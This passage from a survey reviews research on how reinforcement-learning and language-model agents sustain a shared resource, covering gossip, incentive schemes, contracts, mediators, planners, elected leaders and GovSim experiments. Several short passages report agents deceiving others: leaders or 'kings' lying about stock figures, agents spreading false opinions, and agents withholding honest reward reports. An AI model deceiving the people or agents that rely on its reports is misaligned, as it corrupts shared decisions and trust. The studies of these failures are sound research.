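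- Firing the time-out beam at an agent whose reputation is zero or better counts as −1. Firing at an agent with a negative reputation has no effect on the shooter's standing.

Agents then average their opinions with those of others within a set distance. An agent's reputation is the population's average opinion of it, smoothed over recent updates. The agent receives this number as extra reward at every step. The researchers compared ten runs each of no opinion sharing, sharing within five squares, and sharing with everyone.

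Suppose one agent has seen another take a last apple and now has an opinion of −0.9 of it, while the other eight observers are at 0. The average opinion is −0.1. If all nine observers share their opinions, each then holds −0.1, so the average does not change. But agents see those they think badly of in red, so nine agents now see the offender in red instead of one. Gossip therefore immediately affects who recognises an offender, and has much less immediate effect on the offender's reward.

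Agents collected more than 110 apples each in all three versions, compared with roughly 50 for independent learners. When gossip was shared more widely, the apples lasted longer and more of the beam's hits landed on agents with bad reputations. Sharing with everyone gave the largest harvest but the lowest equality, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation was targeted wherever it went. Sharing within five squares kept most of the gain in sustainability without the loss of equality. Without sharing, the time the apples lasted varied widely between runs. The distance gossip travelled mattered much less in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where 15 agents met in random groups of five and cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds at every distance tested.

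These are the most relevant results on reputation for a commons, but the added reward is large. At each step, a perfect reputation gives an agent as much reward as picking an apple. Agents picked an apple only once in many steps, so more of their reward may have come from reputation than from the harvest. The designers also wrote the rules of conduct. The experiment therefore shows that agents will follow a good rule when their peers' opinions affect their reward enough, but not whether they could arrive at such a rule on their own.

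Enforcement remains voluntary. An agent that fires at an offender loses picking time and gets no bonus, though it may gain from having one fewer rival. The system also relies on honest gossip, and Wu and Silva acknowledge that an agent could spread false opinions of its competitors.

### Paying others to hold back

Like fines, payments can make restraint more profitable than over-harvesting. The November fisher loses 0.6 tonnes by leaving a tonne in the water, while the four neighbours gain 1.6 tonnes between them. If they paid the fisher 1 tonne, everyone could be better off. However, each neighbour gains only 0.4 tonnes, so none would pay the necessary 0.6 alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Paying in advance is also risky without a binding contract, because the fisher could keep the payment and take the tonne anyway.

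The simplest design is gifting, which gives each agent an extra action that sends a reward to another agent. An ordinary learner has trouble discovering that gifts are worthwhile, because a gift works by changing what the recipient learns. The recipient may not behave differently until many episodes later, when the giver cannot connect the change to the gift.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with LIO, a method in which the giver predicts how its incentives will change the recipient's learning. LIO is closely related to opponent shaping, which trains an agent to account for how its actions affect what others learn. In the formulas below, θⱼ stands for the settings of the recipient's policy, ηᵢ for the settings of the giver's incentive rule, and J for an agent's expected total reward.

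1. The giver observes its surroundings and the others' actions, and its payment rule sets a reward for each of the other N − 1 agents. It cannot pay itself.
2. The recipient learns from its own reward plus the payments. Its policy becomes θⱼ′ = θⱼ + β∇Jⱼ(θⱼ, ηᵢ), where β is how far it moves in one update.
3. The giver works out how a small change in ηᵢ would alter θⱼ′, and how the altered policy would affect the giver's own reward from the environment.
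4. It adjusts ηᵢ in the direction that raises Jᵢ(θ′).

On the lake, a fisher using this method could learn that rewarding a neighbour's restraint in one season leads to more fish in later ones. In its basic form, the method requires the rewarding agent to know the other agents' network settings and how they update those settings. Competing owners would rarely disclose this information, so Yang and colleagues also describe a version in which the rewarding agent estimates it from behaviour, though this adds another source of error.

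### Incentives when rewards change

A payment large enough to encourage restraint today may be too small if apples become more valuable. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* tested this with a method called DRIVE, which sets incentives from differences in reward instead of fixed amounts:

1. An agent whose latest outcome is at least as good as it expected reports its reward to the agents it can see.
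2. Each of them replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reply is negative if the sender is doing better.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each responder subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperating partner gets 0 and the partner gets −3. The partner replies with −3, which leaves the exploiter with −3 and the partner with 0. Swapping these payoffs makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. On the lake, suppose one fisher takes 11 tonnes, the others take 10, and only the one taking 11 sends a report. That fisher's reward falls by 1 tonne's worth to 10, while each of the other four gets 11, a combined gain of 4, so the incentives are not a transfer of actual fish. Like inequity aversion, the method does nothing to stop fishers who all over-harvest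 equally.

The researchers compared DRIVE with LIO and with MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In Harvest with 12 agents and unchanged rewards, DRIVE and MATE made the apples last longest, with MATE slightly ahead. The researchers then gradually changed the value of every reward over 4,000 rounds of training. In one test, the value of an apple rose to about five times its original level, so a token worth one apple at the start would be worth a fifth of an apple by the end. In another, an apple's value fell to about a fiftieth of its original level, and the same token would end up worth about 55 apples.

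Steady changes of this kind hardly affected DRIVE. Its results dipped when an oscillating schedule brought rewards close to zero, then recovered. MATE withstood only the gradual increase, and only in Harvest; elsewhere it sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives. LIO, which learns how much to reward other agents, adapted well in a four-agent coin-collecting game but not in Harvest. These averages come from 20 runs per method, which makes them more reliable than most results in this field.

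However, DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. In the paper's two-player analysis, an exploiter that never reports its reward avoids the penalty and keeps its full gain. A false report could also lead to a penalty for an innocent agent. An operator could prevent both problems by reading the rewards directly, but then the agents would no longer be running the system themselves.

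### What each method needs

| Method | What agents must observe | Access to others' learning | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sanctions | Every punishment and every decision not to punish, with the view at the time | No | Up to 16 agents tested; the record grows with the number of encounters |
| Bounties for hitting offenders | A visible mark, which the game supplies | No | Any agent nearby can enforce, but someone must detect violations |
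| Reputation for cleaning | Each agent's recent contribution | No | Groups of five tested; one figure per agent |
| Gossip | Nearby conduct and other agents' opinions | No | Ten agents tested in Harvest; one opinion for every pair |
| LIO | Every other agent's actions | Yes, or a model of it | Each agent needs a payment and a model for every other agent |
| DRIVE | Rewards that nearby agents report | No | Twelve agents tested; up to 44 exchanges per agent per step at that size |

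The public record of sanctions has an advantage in systems with several owners, because Vinitsky and colleagues' agents never have to reveal their rewards. Gossip also keeps rewards private, but something has to collect every agent's opinions to calculate each reputation, even when agents don't share their opinions with one another. DRIVE needs the least information about distant agents, and its penalty does not weaken as the group grows, because the penalty depends only on the neighbour that is doing worst. None of these experiments had more than 16 agents interacting at once, so it is unknown how the methods would behave in groups of hundreds.

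### Telling restraint from exclusion

When agents can disable one another, a resource may last simply because too few of them are free to use it. Suppose each of the five fishers wants 12.5 tonnes a month, but the group always keeps one of them in port, in rotation. The other four land 50 tonnes, the lake refills every month and the reserve gap is 0. Over time, each fisher averages 10 tonnes a month. But none of them is showing restraint. If the bans stopped, they would take 62.5 tonnes from the full lake in the first month, take 62.5 of the remaining 75 tonnes in the second, and empty the lake in the third.

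The difference shows in two figures. Peace, the average number of agents in play, is 4 instead of 5, and the catch per active fisher is 12.5 tonnes instead of 10. A study of agents with a time-out beam should report both. A credible threat of punishment can produce real restraint, but agents then seldom need to carry it out, so peace should be high.

The most direct test is to disable the beam after training while keeping the agents' policies fixed. If the orchard lasted only because the beam kept some agents out, the apples should start running out as soon as all the agents can pick. If the apples last, the agents have learned to hold back. The agents can then keep learning without the beam to test whether their restraint depends on the threat. Agents that held back only to avoid the beam should gradually return to over-harvesting.

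As a further control, researchers can remove ordinary independent learners at random, keeping as many out of play as the trained agents do. If this preserves the orchard equally well, the benefit comes from having fewer pickers, not from sanctions or reputations. Replacing the time-out with a fine also rules out exclusion as the explanation, but the comparison is less exact because a fine changes the incentives too.

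In the gossip experiments, agents with reputations disabled one another less than independent learners did, and their apples lasted longer, so extra exclusion can't explain the improvement. Exclusion might explain part of the difference between the three versions of gossip, because apples lasted longest when agents shared opinions with everyone, but those agents were slightly less peaceful than in the other two versions. In the tests of changing rewards, MATE's agents were more peaceful than DRIVE's under most schedules, even where DRIVE sustained the apples better. Some of DRIVE's advantage could therefore come from tagging, and a run without the tagging beam would show how much.

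## Changing the rules of access

Exclusion spoils a test of restraint, but it may be a good solution for someone who only needs the resource to last. Fisheries have closed seasons and computing services have usage limits. A designer can impose rules like these without changing the agents' goals. However, someone has to set the rules and something has to enforce them, and both tasks require information that may be hard to get.

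| Change | Who sets the rule | Who enforces it | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking by a common signal | The agents, by learning | Nobody | A shared clock and each agent's own record |
| Quota | A manager | Whoever can refuse or punish an excess catch | The stock and every catch |
| Contract that moves rewards | One agent proposes, and all must accept | The system, automatically | Every action, or a state that reveals who did what |
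| Mediator that acts for agents who opt in | The designer, or the agents by vote | The mediator | Who has opted in, and what they face |
| Planner that allocates the resource | Training towards a goal the designer picks | The planner, by withholding shares | The stock and each user's record |
| Elected leader | The winning candidate | Nobody, if each agent still chooses its catch | The stock and every catch |
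| Laws written as code | A majority of the agents | The software that runs the system | Whatever the law refers to |

### Taking turns by an arbitrary signal

The least demanding change is to give the agents a clock. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained groups of up to 64 agents in a simulated fishery based on economists' models of commercial fishing. At each step an agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Its catch is proportional to its effort and to the stock, so fish are easier to catch when there are more of them. If fishing leaves a stock x, the next step starts with

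x·exp(r(1 − x/S))

where r is the growth rate and S is the level at which an unfished stock settles. The agents can't see the stock, the other agents or even how many others there are. Each one learns with PPO from its own last effort and catch.

The researchers then added one input, a signal that cycles through a fixed sequence of numbers and is unrelated to the fish. Four agents with a four-value signal split into pairs, one fishing on the odd values and the other on the even ones. In groups that sustained the same fishery without the signal, all four agents fished at every step, at about 40 per cent effort. Two agents with a three-value signal took turns fishing on two of the values and both rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover.

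Two agents fishing hard put the same pressure on the stock as four fishing gently, so the benefit comes from learning. The more agents there are, the harder it is for each one to tell whether its own restraint helped. Agents with no common input choose independently, so they sometimes all fish hard at once. A shared number lets them reliably take turns, with one resting while another fishes.

Adding the signal raised total reward by 258 per cent on average and widened the range of scarcity in which the fishery lasted by 46 per cent. The largest gain, 3,306 per cent, reflects how little the groups without a signal earned. Once fish were plentiful, the gain fell below 10 per cent. The length of the cycle didn't have to match the number of agents. For 32 agents, cycles of 16 to 48 values all more than tripled total reward, and longer ones generally did better. The learning algorithm mattered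 more. When they used DDPG, another standard method, Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable policy with or without the signal.

On the 100-tonne lake, five fishers could take turns, each landing 50 tonnes in their own month. Because twelve months don't divide evenly by five, two fishers would get three turns and the others two, giving an equality of 0.90 for the year. A longer season would even this out. A bigger problem is that nothing stops a fisher from going out in somebody else's month, or from taking all 100 tonnes in their own. In the simulated fishery, the limit on effort largely prevents one agent from emptying the stock when the group is big. With 64 agents, one agent at full effort takes at most about 5 per cent of the stock in a step, even in the scarcest setting. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a clock helps agents coordinate, but weak evidence that it would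 restrain an agent able to empty the resource alone.

### Quotas

A quota limits the catch directly. The obvious quota on the lake, 10 tonnes a month for each fisher, is fragile because it is fixed. Suppose disease kills 2 tonnes of fish just before January's fishing. A combined catch of 50 tonnes leaves 48, which doubles to 96. Repeating that catch each month reduces the stock to 92, 84, 68 and then 36, and in June the fishers empty the lake without breaking the rule.

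A better quota always leaves 50 tonnes in the water. After the same accident, the fishers take 48 tonnes in January and the lake is full again in February. If the manager's reading is always 5 tonnes too high, the stock settles at 90 tonnes and the monthly catch at 45, so the fishers catch less than they could but the stock doesn't collapse. However, this quota requires a new reading every month.

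A group can also deplete a resource while every agent stays within its individual limit. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes a fishery with a stock of 3,000 fish, where each agent may request up to 100 a round. Four agents at that limit take 400 a round, while twenty take 2,000 and exhaust the stock in the second round. In a game in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a tree dies if agents collect more than five apples from it, but the regulation allows each agent three, so two agents can kill a tree without breaking the rule.

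In that game, four agents comply and one takes up to five apples, so somebody has to notice the offender. In the 3,000-fish game, the agents can report one another, which makes enforcement depend on their honesty. An operator that meters every request doesn't have to rely on the agents' honesty, which is probably the strongest argument for quotas in computing systems.

A learning system can also set the quota. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes an example in which an agent observes the number of fish, chooses the total allowed catch and receives the actual harvest as its reward. Because this agent doesn't compete with other harvesters, it has no reason to overfish before they do, as independent learners have. But its reward doesn't account for how the fishers divide the catch, and a known end date would lead it to allow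 them to deplete the stock just before that date.

### Contracts

Gifts between agents have the weakness that the recipient can keep the gift and over-harvest anyway. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents agree to binding transfers before play starts. The procedure has three steps:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which is a rule for moving reward between agents depending on the state and on what they do. The transfers always sum to zero.
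2. Every other agent accepts or refuses, and a single refusal cancels the contract.
3. The agents play. They remain free to choose any action, but if the contract is in force, the system makes the transfers automatically.

In a small example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the partner gets −3. The contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, so a lone defector and the partner each get −1.5. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players gain by signing because they get −1 each instead of the −2 they expect without a contract.

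The fishers could agree that anyone who takes more than 10 tonnes in a month pays the others for each extra tonne. In November, the price would need to be as high as a fine, but nobody would lose fishing time charging it, because the system collects it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in games where every agent sees the full state, if one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat that it would not want to carry out.) The others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than having none, so the proposer does best by making the total as large as possible and keeping whatever is left after giving the others that minimum.

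The lake shows how unequal the division can be. Without a contract, far-sighted fishers with a known end date land only 20 tonnes each, while the best possible total is 650 tonnes, including the December raid. A proposer could offer the other four the equivalent of 20 tonnes each and keep 570, which would give an equality score of 0.32. The lake would still end the year empty, because the contract maximizes the fishers' total catch and fish left in December don't count toward it. Limiting the size of the transfers would make the division fairer but might reduce the total. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem fails when an agent can use its own contract to strengthen its position before another agent makes an offer.

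The experiments used groups of two, four and eight PPO agents. In Harvest, the contract fined an agent for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby and split the fine among the other agents. The agents learned how large the fine should be, from 0 to 10 apples' worth, but the researchers wrote the rule. Ordinary training worked poorly in the harder games, probably because agents' results under a contract are a misleading measure of its value until they have learned to act under it. The researchers therefore spent the first nine-tenths of training on randomly drawn contracts, and the rest teaching the agents to propose and accept contracts.

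With this method, groups of four and eight agents in Harvest earned more than independent learners or agents that could send gifts, and at least as much as a single controller trained to run all the agents. The controller can fall short of the best possible result because it has to search an enormous set of joint actions. With two agents, independent learners did best, because the map was so large that the agents hardly competed. These comparisons use total rewards, so they show that contracts made the orchard more productive but do not directly measure the state it was left in.

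### Mediators and the CoopEval comparison

A mediator makes decisions for agents that choose to delegate to it. Suppose a mediator on the lake announces that each month it will take 10 tonnes for each fisher if all five delegate, and 20 tonnes for each fisher who delegates if anyone stays out. A fisher who stays out gets 20 tonnes in January and nothing afterwards, because the stock collapses. Delegating would bring 120 tonnes over the year, so everyone has a reason to join. However, the stock also collapses if a single fisher stays out by mistake.

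*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) replaces fixed plans of this kind with a mediator that learns alongside the agents. Every k steps, each agent chooses whether to commit to the mediator or play independently. The mediator's reward is the sum of the committed agents' rewards. If all five fishers committed, it would maximize its reward by preserving the lake, but if only three did, it would get no reward for leaving fish for the other two.

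*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators and contracts with two more familiar mechanisms: repetition, where the same players meet many times, and reputation, where partners change every round and each player sees a record of the partner's past conduct. The players were six language models instructed to maximise their own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. None of them is now among the strongest available. They played every combination of opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price.

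For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and chose one by approval voting. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
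| Reputation, with the histories of past partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. The differences in the first column therefore come from how the models responded to each mechanism. Changing partners hurt cooperation the most. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record at all, and they did worse when they had more history to read. Contracts probably did best because they left the models the least to work out. Once a good contract was in force, cooperating was often the best action regardless of what the others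 did, and a group usually needed only one good proposal.

The selection results are too optimistic for a system with many owners. Cooperation rises to nearly 1 partly because the process removes weak players such as GPT-4o, and the operator of an open system may be unable to remove them.

None of these games has a renewable stock. Even when the games are repeated, each round starts afresh, so over-use in one round doesn't reduce what is available in the next. CoopEval shows which mechanisms language models can use to trust one another, which is part of a commons dilemma, but it doesn't test whether the models can judge how much of a resource to leave. Without that judgment, they could agree to a contract that sets the harvest limit too high and commits everyone to depleting the lake.

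### A planner trained on simulated people

A commons dilemma often has both a good equilibrium and a bad one. The review *Deep mechanism design* suggests that a social planner could use incentives or penalties to steer a group towards the good one. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) built such a planner and tested it on people in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*.

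Four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round the planner hands out some or all of the pool. Players keep what they like and return the rest, which then grows by 40 per cent. If the planner hands out all 200 units, the players have to return about 143 for the pool to refill, so they can keep about 57 between them.

The researchers compared the planner with three simple rules, all versions of one formula:

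share of player i = w·R/4 + (1 − w)·R·cᵢ/Σⱼcⱼ

Here R is the size of the pool and cᵢ is the amount player i returned in the previous round. At w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, so a player can return nothing without falling behind the others. At w = 0 shares are proportional to returns, so a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in every later round. The mixed rule sets w at 0.5.

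The researchers recorded several hundred human games and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train the planner on these simulated players, with the total that players kept as its reward. In the first test, 160 new groups of four each played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule and 40 under the planner.

| Allocation | Games that lasted with at least one active player | Games that lasted with all four |
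|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Trained planner | 65% | About 36% |

Players under the planner kept about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the three on that measure, and inequality was about half that under the proportional rule. But the planner kept all four players in the game only slightly more often than the mixed rule did, and the average number of active players did not differ significantly between the two.

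The planner made generous, fairly equal offers when the pool was full and was much stricter when it was low. It cut off players who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The proportional rule had excluded players permanently, which left some groups with only one player who could use the pool.

Koster and colleagues then copied this pattern with a rule people could understand, w = (R/200)²². With 198 units in the pool, the rule divides about 80 per cent of them equally and the rest according to returns. At 180 units, it divides only 10 per cent equally. In a second experiment, the simple rule matched the planner's total earnings and divided them more equally. A retrained planner later earned slightly more than the rule but again divided the earnings less equally.

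Players much preferred the simple rule and called it fairer. But they had read a clear explanation of it, while the researchers deliberately told them only the planner's goal, so they may have preferred the simple rule partly because it was explained. In practice, a trained planner can be most useful as a source of ideas for a rule that its users can check.

The game differs importantly from an ordinary commons, as the researchers acknowledge, because players can't take from the pool themselves. The planner decides how much each one receives, so its job resembles setting quotas that nobody can exceed, whereas an agent on the open lake could ignore the planner.

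Planners can also offer payments or recommend connections between people. *Incentive-based MARL Approach for Commons Dilemmas in Property-based Environments* (Pelcner, do Carmo Alves and colleagues, 2024) simulates a regulator with a limited budget that pays landowners to set aside land for pollinating insects. The regulator trains a neural network to predict each landowner's response and tests payments on these models first. This cut spending by up to half compared with a standard scheme of added rewards, while still meeting the pollinator target. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner trained to recommend which people in a network should be connected. Cooperation ended at 77.7 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent in fixed networks. Like the pool's planner, this one was conciliatory towards defectors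 and did not simply isolate them.

### Leaders and laws in groups of language models

Language-model agents can follow a rule stated in ordinary words, so a leader may be able to guide them without the power to force them. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. Candidates with assigned attitudes, from altruistic to competitive, each publish a harvesting policy, and the group votes. Every agent then privately chooses its own catch. Only the leader sees the true figures, and it can give the others false ones when it reports them.

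Across three models, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6 per cent longer and caught 55.4 per cent more than groups without leaders. The results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful show where the improvement came from.

| Leadership | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Runs that lasted | Total catch | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 | 0.79 |
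| Permanent leader who values the group | 5.8 | 90% | 221 | 0.97 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 1.1 | 0% | 101 | 0.78 |

A good permanent leader did better than elections on every measure, while a competitive one did not help, so the leader's attitude was what mattered. Elections helped because the agents usually voted for candidates who valued the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes. Elections are therefore useful when nobody knows in advance which candidate to trust. The comparison with leaderless groups somewhat overstates the benefit of elections, because the elected groups also contained losing candidates whom the researchers had told to care about others, and those agents took small catches.

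Rehm let agents write laws as short Python programs. Software tested each proposal on a copy of the fishery, and those that passed by majority vote then ran automatically every round. Nearly half of the proposals were catch limits, and about a third of those passed.

When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but with 40 runs in each condition, the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could no longer feed everyone, lawmaking made no clear difference. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch falls to 28 units a round. Five agents need 35 units and four need 28, so expelling one early could have saved the rest. The agents often proposed expulsions, but passed only 1.6 per cent of the expulsion proposals whose preview named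 a victim.

In this version, the share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5 to 15 per cent when one agent could enact laws alone, though the increase could be due to chance. It rose to 27.5 per cent with a shared treasury of 100 units, and nearly all of those successful runs ended with all five agents still in the group. Extended reasoning also reached 27.5 per cent, but every successful run involved expelling members, which the measure does not count as failure.

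The wording of the ballot also had a large effect, which gives whoever designs it influence over the law. Rehm took one expulsion law and varied only when it took effect and what voters saw. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named who would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal came later and the preview showed no victim. Most voters described the removal in their own words, so they had noticed it.

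### Who restrains the rule-maker

A critic could say that all these arrangements only move the commons dilemma to whoever sets or enforces the rule. The contract's proposer can keep nearly all the gains, the elected leader can lie about the catch, and the planner pursues whatever goal its designer chose.

Borah's experiments with unequal power are the best support for this objection. In one version, the king moves last and may take everything left in the pool. In another, a "boss" also moves last but has the same limit on what it can take as the other agents. In a third, the king also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could lie. GPT-5 groups survived every run with a boss and none with a king.

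Being able to calculate a sustainable harvest or detect lies did not protect the pool. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable harvests correctly, yet its groups collapsed in the first round under a king. The o4-mini model detected every false announcement in a separate test, but its groups lasted barely more than a round because the subordinates could not act on what they knew.

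Still, most of those kings served their own interests badly. Suppose four fishers on the lake keep to 10 tonnes a month and the fifth may take any amount. If the fifth is patient, it would do best to take 10 tonnes a month through November and the remaining 60 in December, for a total of 170. Emptying the lake in January would bring only 60. Giving one agent power over a resource can therefore give it a reason to look after the resource, as the lone tagger did in the orchard, but only if the agent is patient, calculates correctly and expects to stay in charge.

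The objection is right that a rule is no better than the party behind it, but moving the problem from the users to a rule-maker can make it smaller. One manager is easier to check than a hundred users, and a manager who takes no share of the catch lacks the main temptation. The gap between the boss and the king also suggests an easy safeguard, which is to apply the harvest limit to the rule-maker as well. Elections and vetoes make it harder to keep a bad ruler or impose a bad contract, although Rehm's agents also voted down laws that might have saved them.

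Anyone testing such a system should replace the rule-maker with a selfish one, give it a false reading of the stock, and measure how long the resource lasts. It is also useful to switch off enforcement, as with the tagging beam, but agents trained under a quota that works perfectly may not have learned any restraint of their own.

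## How language-model agents manage a shared resource without special training

A language-model agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error that a resource can run out, because it has already been trained on a great deal of human writing, including writing about overfishing. The learners in Harvest began by acting at random. A language-model agent can also read the regrowth rule in its instructions and talk to the other agents, and rewording those instructions may change how it acts. The experiments below don't retrain the models, so they test how the models already behave.

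Language-model agents can empty a shared lake of fish for several reasons. They may misjudge how much the fish stock can regrow. They may fail to agree on a limit, even if each would hold back if the others did. Or each may pursue a larger catch whatever the others do. Clearer rules would help with the first problem, and a chance to talk would help with the second. The third requires different incentives or further training. The survival rate alone can't distinguish these causes, so useful experiments change one thing at a time.

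### A month in GovSim

GovSim takes five agents, normally copies of one model, through up to twelve months. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how much to take, and all the catches happen at once.
2. The simulation announces what each agent took.
3. The agents discuss the situation freely.
4. The stock regrows by the doubling rule of the 100-tonne lake, but if it falls below 5 units it collapses for good.

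The resource comes in three versions with the same arithmetic. In the fishery, agents catch fish from a shared lake. In the pasture, they choose how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares, and each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month. In the pollution version, they own factories, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1 per cent of a river. The instructions explain the rules without encouraging restraint or greed.

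Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in 2024, and most never kept a resource going for the full year. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53.3 per cent of runs (8 of 15), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7 per cent (7 of 15) and GPT-4-turbo with 40 per cent (6 of 15). Each model had only five runs of each of the three versions, so the order of the top three means little. All these models are now long out of date. The models did better in the fishery than in the other two versions, possibly because an agent there has to track only fish, instead of both sheep and grass.

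Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery test in 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept the fishery going for the full year in all three runs, and the smaller models again failed within about two months. DeepSeek-V3, a new addition to the test, also lasted the full year and caught 119 of a possible 120 tonnes per agent. Their results support the original finding for the fishery, but they didn't test the two harder versions.

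Agents first talk after the first catch, and by then five agents taking 20 tonnes each have already emptied the lake. In the 2024 tests, groups of Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and some other models used up the whole resource in the first month of every run. Poor negotiation can't explain these failures, because the agents had no chance to talk before the resource was gone.

Piatti and colleagues also tested the models' understanding outside the simulation, with 150 problems for each of four skills. Differences in one skill, choosing a sustainable catch without group discussion, accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models, yet no model chose the sustainable catch more than 30 per cent of the time. Better models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation doesn't prove that this skill causes survival. But the low scores show that many of these models chose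 unsustainable catches even when no other agent was involved.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Piatti and colleagues applied this idea by adding one sentence to each agent's memory to warn it that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, groups then lasted four months longer and each agent took 29 more units. Curvo and colleagues found similar gains in the fishery.

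| Model | Months survived without the sentence | With it | Tonnes per agent without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 20 | 120 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 | 23 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 71 | 116 |

The researchers present this as moral reasoning, but the sentence also includes the sustainable limit, so the agents don't have to calculate it. GPT-4o's results suggest that the limit matters more than the moral appeal. Its agents were already under-using the lake, and a plea to consider others would be unlikely to make them catch more, while knowing the limit would. Testing an instruction that asks the same question without giving the limit would separate the two effects.

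Greed can't have been the main obstacle for GPT-4o-mini. The sentence didn't change what an agent could gain by overfishing, yet the model's agents went from emptying the lake to taking exactly the sustainable amount. Some older models still failed even when told the limit, including Llama 2, whose agents collapsed the fish stock in the first month.

### What agents can settle by talking

When Piatti and colleagues switched off discussion for the four models that survived most often, over-use rose by 22 per cent. In most conversations, agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. More than half of their messages were negotiation, and only about 1 per cent made excuses or threatened punishment. These agreements are not binding, unlike the laws that Rehm's agents could pass, so they work only if agents keep their word.

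Discussion can also correct an agent that overfishes, if the damage is small enough to repair. Curvo and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini agents, which overfish at first, with DeepSeek-V3 agents. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished alongside four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the fish stock lasted the year in every run. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in January, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock lasted the year in one run in three, and with three or four it never did.

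The arithmetic of the lake makes this plausible. If one agent takes 20 tonnes and four take 10, the lake starts February at 80 tonnes, and the group can restore it by taking 6 tonnes each. If three agents take 20, it starts February at 40, and a month without fishing would bring it back only to 80. Skilled agents also didn't always recover from a mistake. GPT-4-turbo had a perfect score when playing with copies of itself, but a group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

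As a harder test, Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a norm, then added a fifth that pursued only its own profit. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. But overall, the average gain fell from 66 units to 35, and equality fell from 94 to 72 per cent. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, down from 8, though that drop could be chance.

Without discussion, each agent has to work out the same division of the resource on its own. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without discussion, using the mid-sized model Qwen3.5-35B, and compared different instructions for how to reason. The table shows the average share of the twelve rounds that each group lasted.

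| Instruction | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 47% | 21% | 12% |
| Predict the others' actions, then respond | 63% | 20% | 14% |
| Work out how to divide the task, then take your part | 99% | 72% | 85% |

Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting what other agents will do backfires, because an agent that expects the rest to harvest has a reason to harvest first. The same distrust made restraint unprofitable for the fishers in November. The evidence is mixed, since agents told to predict did slightly better overall than agents given the plain instruction. Agents using a different prediction method, inferring one another's intentions, did worse than both groups, and every pollution game they played collapsed in the first round.

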